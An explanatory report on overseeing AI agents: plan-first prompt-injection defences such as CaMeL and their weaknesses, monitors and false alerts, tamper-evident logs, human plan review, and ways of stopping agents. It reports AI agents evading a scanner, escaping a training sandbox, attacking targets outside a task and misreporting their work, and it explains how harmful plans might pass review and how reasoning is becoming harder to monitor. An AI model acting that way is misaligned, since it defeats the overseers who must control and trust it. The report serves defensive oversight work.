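Checking actions against a plan protects better against prompt injection if the plan is complete before the agent reads any untrusted material, because text hidden in that material then can't add a step. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, works this way.

Suppose a user wants an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". Following the description by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL would work like this:

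1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages where the planning model can't see them.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, so if a message tells it to forward the company's files, it can't.
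4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Bob's address gets a tag for the untrusted channel, and anything calculated from it inherits the tag.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The last two steps matter because an attacker could post a false address for Bob in the channel. The program would run exactly as written and send the attacker the message meant for Bob. A policy against untrusted recipients would stop this, but it would also block the user's harmless request when the address is correct, because that address comes from the channel too.

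### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Other researchers have measured this drop in success rate with newer models, and their figures differ widely. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran five models with CaMeL's fixed programs but without its policies. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

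CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its policies are enforced. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. With two models, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without policies, and 37.5% with them. These figures are rough because there are only 16 different tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and none of 629 attacks on it succeeded.

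Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested attacks on groups of agents that delegate work to each other. CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL could add little protection for the strongest models in these tests. But the attacks came from a published benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten every frontier model in a large public competition.

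Most task failures happened because the program had to be complete before anyone knew what the data would look like. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can make another call, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in the program. In several runs, an agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued unchanged.

This problem is serious for long jobs because they are better declared in stages. The database agent writes Saturday's plan after spending Friday night reading customer records. If the model that writes the plan has read those records, hidden text in one of them can add a step. One option is to give the planning model only facts in a fixed format, such as "2% of addresses are longer than 60 characters". An attacker might falsify that number but couldn't use it to insert an instruction. The drawback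 is that the planner would have to decide how to repair the addresses without seeing any of them.

### What an injection can still do

Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Fixing the plan should be enough to stop these attacks. For example, an attacker cannot move money if the plan only covers summarising past payments. In the other 47, the plan already contained the calls the attacker needed, so the defence had to rely on controlling the data.

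A plan can also be so flexible that fixing it in advance achieves little. One banking task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which let the file's author choose which tool to use. Two attacks succeeded this way when CaMeL ran without policies, although neither added a step to the program.

This problem, called *branch steering*, grows with the number of branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The programs averaged about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with four branches and five calls on AgentDojo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds checks on the requests these agents send to websites and tools. With an approved map of a website, the software can allow one operation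 on the site and refuse another. An open problem is how an agent should recover from an unexpected screen when its planner can't look at it.

These checks can also fail when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three agents, each protected by CaMeL, send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their programs. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as the user's words and added the outside email to its plan. Sending the summary through a separate channel that no planning model reads reduced the attack success rate in the benchmark from 0.2% to zero.

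Newer defences try to complete some of the tasks that earlier ones could not. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies DRIFT, ACE and PFI as defences that isolate the planner, as CaMeL does, and FIDES as one that tracks where data came from. SecureClaw lets the agent choose each tool call after seeing the last result, as agents usually do. It completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, and few attacks on it succeeded.

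Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, comes closer to declaring a plan. It tests its program in a simulated bank and corrects any errors before running it on the real one. The program can also *endorse* an untrusted value, which means stating in advance that the agent will act on it. Using GPT-5.2 and with its data checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A human reviewer could usefully start with the endorsements, because they show where the user is relying on someone else's data.

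CaMeL's tracking of data also has flaws. It tags a variable only on the branch the program takes, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Garby and colleagues avoided this kind of error with a computer-checked proof that their interpreter tracks data correctly.

### Secure compared with what?

An agent that answers emails has to let outsiders influence what it does, so "no outsider may affect the agent" is too strict a definition of security. In November 2026, Dongol proposed comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted material. The real agent is *relatively secure* if it lets an attacker tell apart two values of the user's private data only if the reference would too.

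Suppose a user lets an agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email says only "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. The agent still counts as secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the email also asks for a password reset code and the agent sends it, the agent isn't secure, because the reference, which follows the plan, would never send the code. The plan determines what the agent may disclose, so nobody has to write a separate list.

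Dongol gave another computer-checked proof, showing that a fence makes any plan relatively secure if it removes, at the first untrusted read, every tool an injection could call and never gives them back. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. The fence's position matters because if the agent loses its sending tool one step after reading the email, an injected message can go out in between.

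The definition has limits that matter for oversight. It covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes the backups without revealing anything doesn't violate it. A monitor that blocks everything counts as perfectly secure, because it blocks the reference too. The definition can also accept a large leak. If the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and learn whether the guess was right, an injection that reveals the whole secret still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets there is a guess that would tell them apart. The definition also doesn't apply to an agent that chooses each step as it goes, because without a fixed plan there is no reference to compare it with.

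### Before or after the action?

| Time of the check | What the software knows | Who or what waits | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job | The plan | The job, once | A bad plan |
| Before each call | The plan, the results so far and the exact call | The agent, at every call | That call |
| After each call | The result as well | Nobody | Further calls |
| After the job | The whole record | Nobody | The same problem next time |

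Take the two-day job with 8,640 calls. If a rule takes five milliseconds to check, checking every call adds 43 seconds to the job. If a model takes two seconds to judge each call, the judging adds almost five hours. (These times are invented, but a language model is generally far slower than a rule.)

Making an agent wait for a check is worthwhile when its action can't be undone. If the database agent copied 5,000 records to an outside server every 40 seconds, up to 450,000 records could leave the company before an hourly review. A faulty copy inside the company can be repeated, so checking it afterwards does little harm. The monitor could therefore check the lock, the switchover and the opening of the new database in advance, and align the rest of the record with the plan later.

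Some steps belong together, such as switching the website and switching billing. The monitor should check both changes before the agent makes the first.

### Records the agent can't rewrite

All these checks depend on an accurate record of what the agent did. Dongol's proofs assume that a trusted interpreter runs the plan and that the model can reach tools and untrusted material only through the monitor. An agent that knows the database password can break the second assumption by connecting to the database directly, so the monitor should hold the password and connect on the agent's behalf.

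Software that the agent can't modify should record:

- the declared plan and each amendment, with the time it took effect
- each call the agent requested, with its exact arguments, including calls the monitor blocked
- the result as the tool returned it, not as the agent described it
- any outside material the agent read, and when
- each approval, with the version of the plan it applied to

Some of what this checking requires may already exist. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) notes that many organisations collect distributed traces, which record how a request passes from one service to another. The paper uses these traces to check whether a system behaves as designed.

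The logging software can make tampering visible by storing a hash with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Somebody who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the software should regularly send the latest one to a separate system that neither the agent nor its operator can alter.

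A chain of hashes shows that nobody has changed the entries in the monitor's record, but not that the record is complete. Checking completeness requires a second source, such as the old database's own log of commands. If that log contains a deletion that is missing from the monitor's record, something has reached the database without going through the monitor.

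## Who reviews the plan and acts on an alert?

In most companies, the person who assigned the job would approve the plan, and software would filter the alerts so that only a few reached a person. Both arrangements can easily fail. People tend to approve plans that look sensible, whether or not they are right, and even a fairly accurate monitor can raise a hundred false alerts for every real one, which makes the real one easy to miss.

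### Can people spot a flawed plan?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people recruited online as they used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as changing currency, paying off a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. The currency plan, for example, put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it would miss one of them.

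One group of participants could edit the plans before they ran, a second could approve or correct each action as it happened, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. For each task, participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, and about the same share trusted the correct ones, so their trust didn't indicate whether a plan was good.

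In fairness to the participants, some flawed plans worked anyway. The unedited credit card plan gave the right result in more than 70% of runs. But the unedited currency plan never worked, yet at least 80% of these participants trusted it.

Letting people edit the plans didn't help much. Only 10% to 13% of those who could edit ended up with both currency transactions done correctly. Their edits also made the three correct plans worse. The quality of those plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and the success rate for setting an alarm fell from around 92% to 79%. Approvers should therefore have a specific reason for each change.

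Letting participants step in while the assistant worked helped more than letting them edit its plan, but it clearly improved results on only one task, the Japan trip. The plan for that task was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so reviewing the plan couldn't have caught the mistake. The assistant succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when nobody checked its actions, and still only 22% to 23% of the time when participants could step in.

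The participants were paid volunteers handling imaginary money, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Someone responsible for a real customer database would probably read more carefully. But all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as risky, which should have made participants more suspicious. Newer models write better plans than GPT-3.5, but this may not make reviewing easier, because a manager who has approved fifty good plans in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

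### What experts notice

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked professional controllers to comment aloud while two experimental agents, Hawk and Falcon, directed simulated traffic. Neither agent is a language model. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for a set of routes and flight levels that gets every aircraft through the airspace safely and efficiently (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). The display marked the other aircraft that limited what the agent could do with a given flight and, for Falcon, also showed the full plans.

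The controllers thought Hawk gave too much weight to the risk of one aircraft catching up with another, because the difference in speed was only 12 knots. They also couldn't see why Hawk kept steering a flight that could have gone back to navigating for itself. In both cases, they compared the agent's decision with what a competent controller would have done, which somebody who had never controlled traffic couldn't do.

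Falcon's complete plans were harder to judge. The controllers saw the benefit of them, but one described the display as "a lot to interpret". Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction, so there was less to show, and the controllers found its behaviour easier to understand. Trust also depended on how an agent had performed, and when one repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, the controllers became steadily more negative about it.

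These preliminary findings come from observation sessions with no control group or deliberately planted errors, so they don't show how often experts would catch a plausible but wrong plan. They do suggest how to present a plan. The database manager should see the six-step outline first, with details available on request. The software could also show the time of the lock alongside every job that uses the old database on Sunday, so the manager doesn't have to remember that billing runs at noon.

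A company can also test the agent before relying on its plans. Carvell and colleagues adapted the assessment that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, uses for its trainees. An instructor watches three half-hour simulations, grades separate skills such as safety and planning, and writes down the evidence for each grade. A certified assessor then decides whether the candidate passes. This takes much longer than approving a single plan, but a company could do it just once for each kind of job.

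### Approval as a habit

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users approved them without reading. But people who expect to approve nearly every request will probably start to skim.

Many users stop giving individual approvals. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic paper also from early 2026, found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

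That is a sensible way to supervise an hour of coding at one's desk, but it wouldn't work for the database agent at three on Saturday morning, when nobody is watching. The company needs software to monitor the agent and a named person on call to respond to alerts. How much time that person spends on them depends heavily on how many are false.

### A hundred false alerts for each real one

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and one of them is a harmful deviation. The monitor detects 95% of harmful deviations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. That sounds accurate, but it produces the following alerts on an average day:

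- real alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alerts: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

There are about 105 false alerts for each real one, so each alert has a 0.9% chance of being real. If each check takes five minutes, getting through them all takes more than eight hours, a full working day.

The numbers are invented, but they show which improvements matter:

| Monitor | False alerts a day | Harmful deviations detected | Chance that an alert is real |
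|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Detects every harmful deviation | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| Flags 0.1% of harmless actions | 10 | 95% | 9% |
| Flags 0.01% of harmless actions | 1 | 95% | 49% |
| Adds a second check to every alert | 5 | 86% | 15% |
| Judges 50 whole tasks instead of single actions | 0.5 | 95% | 66% |

Detecting every harmful action would hardly change the chance that an alert is real, because almost all the alerts come from the 9,999 harmless actions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would make each alert roughly ten times as likely to be real.

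The second check in the table passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. It might be a slower model that reads the surrounding actions. It removes 95 false alerts a day, but the two checks together miss about 14% of harmful deviations instead of 5%. The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If both make mistakes on the same confusing log entries, the second will remove fewer false alerts.

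Grouping by task looks best, but how much it helps depends on how the monitor judges a task. Say the day's 10,000 actions belong to 50 tasks of 200 actions each. If the monitor can judge a whole task and still be wrong only 1% of the time, it raises a false alert about every other day. But if it merely combines the alerts for single actions, the probability of at least one false alert in a harmless task is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The manager would then get around 43 false alerts a day instead of 100, and most tasks would still be flagged.

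Combining alerts works better when they share a cause. If a manager moves the lock to three o'clock and nobody updates the stored plan, a dozen later steps may look early. One alert that lists all twelve steps as an hour early would take a minute to resolve. Keeping the plan up to date prevents such alerts, as it does with aircraft.

As agents become safer, a larger share of alerts will be false. If harmful deviations happen once a month instead of once a day and nothing else changes, there will be more than 3,000 false alerts for each real one, and the person answering them will have even less reason to believe the next one.

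### Do false alerts make controllers slower?

Air traffic controllers may be an exception to the common worry that people who receive too many false alarms will ignore a real one. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres.

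Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But there was no evidence that they ignored real alerts or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

This is encouraging for aviation, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from people who supervise agents.

 

Controllers had fewer than one false alert for each real one, whereas the monitor above produces a hundred false alerts for each real one. They were also already following the traffic, so they could quickly dismiss a false alert and act on a real conflict without waiting for an alert. The database manager, woken by a message about step 4, hasn't been following the agent's work and has to reconstruct it from the action record.

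The alert should give the manager enough information to decide how to respond, including the planned step, the action the agent took or tried to take, the last approved amendment, and what will happen if nobody responds. A company can also plant harmless deviations from time to time and measure how long people take to notice them, since real deviations are too rare to provide this information.

### Choosing a response

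Stopping the agent at every deviation would cost more than most deviations do. For the database agent, the responses might look like this:

| Response | Example of a deviation | Who decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | The agent compares one batch twice | Software | Perhaps nobody ever reads the log |
| Ask for an explanation | It skips the comparison for one batch | Software, which sends the answer to the manager | The explanation may be wrong |
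| Require an amendment | It starts to shorten addresses, which the plan doesn't mention | Software or the manager, depending on the change | The work waits |
| Pause | It tries to lock the old database on Friday night | Software, then the manager | The job may be half finished |
| Undo | It has shortened 20,000 addresses incorrectly | The manager | Good work may disappear with the bad |
| Revoke access | It tries to send records to an outside server | Software, immediately | The agent can no longer clean up after itself |

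The response to an alert should depend on how much harm the action could do and whether it can be undone. A single attempt to send out customer records justifies revoking the agent's access, while fifty repeated comparisons only need to be logged.

If the monitor checks an action before it happens, it can also block that one action and let the rest of the job continue. This is often the mildest way to prevent harm. The responses in the table then address what the attempt suggests about the agent.

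An explanation is useful when it points to something the manager can check. If the agent reports that it skipped a batch because the batch was empty, the manager can confirm this in the old database. The manager shouldn't close a serious alert on the basis of a plausible explanation alone, because agents sometimes misreport their own work.

A company can revoke an agent's access without the agent's cooperation, whereas the controllers who called Germanwings 9525 could not stop the plane's descent themselves. But the company has to cancel all the agent's credentials, including any that the agent has passed to another program.

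### When stopping is dangerous

Pausing the database agent on Friday night does little harm, because the old database is still in service and the copying can resume later. A pause just after four o'clock on Sunday does more harm. The agent has locked the old database and hasn't yet opened the new one, so customers can't change an address or place an order. If it has switched the website but not billing, the two services are also reading from different databases. The locks prevent the records from diverging, but only while they are left in place.

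If the agent is paused or the monitor revokes its access, the agent can't carry out its declared fallback of returning both services to the old database. Somebody else must be able to do so, using a script and credentials that don't depend on the agent.

Air traffic controllers have a good general answer to this problem. Carvell and colleagues describe how trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. If one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path, the controller first clears it to climb only to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and lets it climb further once they have passed. If the controller is distracted or the radio fails before the second instruction, the two aircraft remain separated.

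An agent's plan can follow the same principle. Most of its steps should end in a state where the agent could safely stop for hours, and the stretch where stopping is dangerous should be as short as possible. The database agent can prepare and test the new settings for the website and billing before it locks anything. The monitor should also be able to identify the steps in the dangerous stretch, so that it finishes or reverses them together instead of pausing between them. It should stop partway only to prevent an action more harmful than a broken website, such as sending out the customer table.

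Someone has to test the fallback before the weekend. On Thursday, the company could run the switchover on copies of both databases, stop the agent at several points, and have a person run the script each time. The test should show whether the website and billing work again, whether any changed records are missing, and how long the fallback takes. Under the declaration, the agent starts its fallback if nobody has approved the last step by 17:30. If the fallback takes 40 minutes in the test, the old system won't be back until 18:10, which is after the deadline, so the company would have to move the 17:30 limit to 17:20 or earlier.

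### How OpenAI monitors and stops its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company handles alerts about models it is developing. The process starts with four automated layers, which are probes that check the model's internal activity for warning signs, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. A human response follows.

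A company would build the system this way to limit how many false alerts reach people. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August post on an earlier stage of this work, the probes run on every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces. At that volume, even a tiny false-alarm rate would produce more alerts than people could review. The later layers use more computing power on fewer cases, and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitored.

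According to the August post, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This is a good default because if nobody answers a question, the agent pauses instead of continuing. It suits research jobs, which can usually stop without hurting anyone outside the company. For the database agent on Sunday afternoon, the default should be to carry out the fallback.

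OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November, describes a separate central system that tracks research jobs and, once somebody decides to stop one, halts the model's output within 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay, which arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service is restored.

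The halt is a small part of the total delay. If the alert and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes, an agent that acts every 20 seconds will take 180 actions before anyone decides to stop it, and at most two more before the halt takes effect. The monitors can avoid this wait by pausing a risky job directly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

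OpenAI had reason to speed up its response. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that an agent had reached the internet from a closed training environment and kept running for two and a half hours.

Cutting off a model's output prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but a script the agent has already started may keep running. If the database agent had launched a program to copy the whole customer table, somebody would have to stop that program too, or cancel the credentials it uses.

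### Does OpenAI compare actions with a plan?

The automated investigators apparently don't compare an agent's actions with its declared plan, at least not in the way that a controller compares a flight with its clearance. The August post says that they look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, but it doesn't list departures from a declared plan. The October post similarly describes the aim as detecting misalignment and unauthorised behaviour. Like access rules, these general standards wouldn't necessarily catch a database lock that came two days early.

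OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds closed research environments, tests and close monitoring before and during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. These measures limit what a model can reach and do, regardless of its declared plan.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case, like a flight plan, has to be written before the activity goes ahead, but it covers the training run and its safeguards rather than the actions an agent will take on a given job.

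The strongest argument for adding a plan comes from an incident at OpenAI. The company reports that a long-running model took a series of steps to get around a scanner, and wrote openly that it was doing so in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring around whole sequences of actions, so that reviewers ask what outcome the actions are leading towards.

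Without a plan, the reviewer has to infer the intended outcome from the task and the actions so far. A declared plan would at least have let software flag the detour around the scanner as steps that nobody had approved.

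## What harm can an agent do without leaving its plan?

An agent can do any harm that its plan permits. Conformance monitoring can show that the database agent did what it declared, but not that the declared work was safe. An agent that has misunderstood its task will usually declare a plan based on the same misunderstanding, and an agent that intends harm can try to get a harmful plan approved.

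### The self-declaration objection

The central objection to declared plans is a short argument:

1. The check compares the agent's actions with a declaration.
2. The agent writes the declaration.
3. An agent that errs or intends harm can therefore write a declaration that its harmful actions will satisfy.
4. So an agent can pass the check and still do harm.

The conclusion is true, and a more accurate monitor wouldn't change it, because a monitor makes no error when it passes a harmful agent that has kept to its plan. How often such harm happens depends on how far the premises hold, and a company can make all of them less true.

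The database manager can write down what the job requires before reading the agent's plan, then compare the two before approving the plan. Someone who starts from the agent's plan is more likely to ask only whether its steps make sense. Reviewers will still miss a lot, as He and colleagues found. A second model could draft its own plan from the same request, although two models with similar training may misread the request in the same way.

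The company can also set the budget and the list of systems the agent may use before the agent drafts its plan. The agent can then still write vague steps, but it can't widen those limits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tightened limits of this kind after an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had internet access to help with the task. In a few runs, they used it to act against real targets outside the task. AISI responded with measures that don't depend on what an agent declares. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

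A malicious agent also has to know what it will do by the time it writes the plan, and the plan has to be broad enough to cover the harm but ordinary enough to be approved. If the agent declares the theft of the customer table as an "off-site backup", the manager sees an outside address in the plan two days before any data leaves.

An agent that is mistaken has neither problem. Its plan matches its actions because both come from the same mistake, and looks innocent because the agent has nothing to hide. So the objection probably applies more to mistakes than to malice.

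The company can check results without using the plan, for example by testing whether the website works and whether customers get the right bills. But some results appear too late, and people check only the ones they have thought of.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 jobs would cause harm if nothing stopped them. In 40 of them the agent leaves its plan, and the monitor catches 95%, or 38. In the other 60 the harm fits the plan. A reviewer spots 15% of these plans, or nine, and checks on results catch half of the remaining 51 in time, so 25 or 26 get through. A perfect monitor would stop only two more harmful jobs, while a reviewer who spotted 30% of the bad plans would prevent four or five more. If the agent learned what the monitor catches, it would do more of its harm within the plan, and the monitor's accuracy would matter even less.

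### A plan too broad to be broken

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect. Comparing actions with a plan works best for detecting unauthorised actions, but fewer actions count as unauthorised when the plan is broad.

One vague line in a plan is enough to allow harm. Suppose the agent declares exact steps for the copying and the lock, then adds "make any other changes the new database needs". It could switch off the nightly backups to speed up the copying, or delete tables it considers redundant, without deviating from its plan.

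An instruction that states only a goal constrains an agent even less. In the tests behind AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers told OpenAI's model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI simulated every action and switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But if "complete the evaluation" had been the whole plan, a monitor would have had no planned steps to compare those attacks with.

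After each job, the company can compare what the plan allowed with what the agent used. If the plan let the agent write to 400 tables and it wrote to 60, the next plan should allow fewer. The same comparison would show whether a drone operator was reserving more airspace than it needed, and it has a similar weakness. Over many jobs it reveals permissions that agents don't need, but if an agent used a spare permission to do harm, that permission would appear to have been needed.

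### A mistaken plan followed exactly

Suppose the old database holds a million records, of which 40,000 belong to closed accounts that the company must keep for tax audits. The agent takes "customers" to mean people with open accounts. It declares that it will copy all customer records and compare every copy with the original. It then selects the open accounts in both databases, finds 960,000 in each, and confirms that they all match.

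The record matches the plan, so the manager who approved "all customer records" gets no alert. The company discovers the gap a year later, when auditors ask about a closed account. By then, somebody has deleted the old database. At Überlingen, too, both aircraft were flying as cleared when the conflict arose.

Better compliance wouldn't help here, and could make things worse. An agent that noticed the closed accounts halfway through and began copying them would set off an alert, which would bring the mistake to the manager's attention. (Agents that fix software bugs can also do worse with a poor plan than with none.)

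A test catches this kind of mistake only if the person who wrote the test didn't make the same mistake. Somebody in the finance department who knows that there are a million records would see that 960,000 is too few. People who use the data should therefore write down the expected totals before the agent starts.

### A permitted action with harmful content

An agent's plan might let it write and run a script that converts addresses to a new format. The action record would show that the agent wrote a file and ran it, as declared. But the script might also round customers' account balances or leave their card numbers readable, and the names of the actions wouldn't reveal either problem.

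Reading the script is a poor solution if the script is long. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) notes how difficult it may be to find a deliberately planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code by looking at the code alone. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than 33 hours.

It is often easier to check what the script changed. The company can run it on a copy of the data and compare every column before and after. Any change outside the address columns is a fault, even if the code looks reasonable.

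Checking the database doesn't work for text that people will read. If the plan includes an email to customers about Sunday's interruption, and the email promises everyone a refund, nothing in the database will look wrong. Someone has to read the email before the agent sends it.

### Harm divided among steps or agents

Two agents can cause harm together while each follows an approved plan. Suppose the database agent copies real customer records to a test system to rehearse the switchover. On the same day, an agent working for the sales team gives an outside contractor access to that test system, which held only invented data until that day. The contractor can now read customer records, although neither plan mentions this.

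Software for drone traffic can find conflicts between plans by comparing volumes of airspace and times, but there is no such general test for harm. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Software could check them all, but only if somebody had already described which combinations are harmful.

A more practical approach is to track the state of each system. When the first agent copies the records to the test system, software labels that system as holding customer data. A rule against giving outsiders access to such systems then blocks the second agent, even if nobody foresaw this pair of plans.

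A single agent can also spread harm over time. Ten jobs that cost $1,900 each stay under a limit of $2,000 per job but cost $19,000 together. The company therefore needs limits on totals as well as on individual jobs. It needs them for data too, because exporting a thousand records for testing may be acceptable once but not if repeated every day.

### Effects outside the record

Copying a million records puts a heavy load on the old database, so on Saturday the company's website slows down and some customers give up before they can pay. The action record contains only successful commands, because each batch arrived intact. The lost orders show up only in the website's statistics.

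Other effects begin after the job ends, when nobody is monitoring the migration. For example, if the new database stores dates differently, the billing software might send every customer two bills on the first of the month.

The declaration should therefore name the systems and people that depend on the work, and somebody should keep watching them after the agent stops. For the migration, this might mean tracking completed orders over the weekend and checking a sample of bills before they go out. This won't catch effects on a party that nobody thought to list, such as a partner company that downloads customer data every night.

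### Can overseers read the intention instead?

In all five cases the actions match the plan, so overseers would like to know what the agent is trying to do. An aircraft monitor that could see the autopilot's target detected a missed turn within a second. An AI agent's closest equivalent to that target is its written reasoning, or chain of thought. If the database agent wrote "customers means open accounts", a reader could catch the mistake on Friday.

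There is good evidence that reading the reasoning helps. OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could see the model's reasoning as well as its actions. In a broader set of tests that OpenAI reported that December, monitoring the reasoning worked far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned longer were also easier to monitor.

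The comparison with the autopilot is imperfect because the autopilot's target makes the aircraft turn, whereas a model's written reasoning may leave out whatever led to its action. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training shapes the reasoning to help the model produce outputs that score well. A monitor later uses the same text to predict what the model will do, and nothing guarantees that the text contains the information required for that prediction.

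*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described the method as promising, imperfect and possibly fragile. By December 2026 it had become weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are declining in its tests of unreleased models. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties are declining faster than they expected.

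One of these properties is that hard problems require written working. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at self-contained mathematics may not carry over fully to planning a weekend's work. Still, deciding which line of a plan could cover an extra action seems much easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem.

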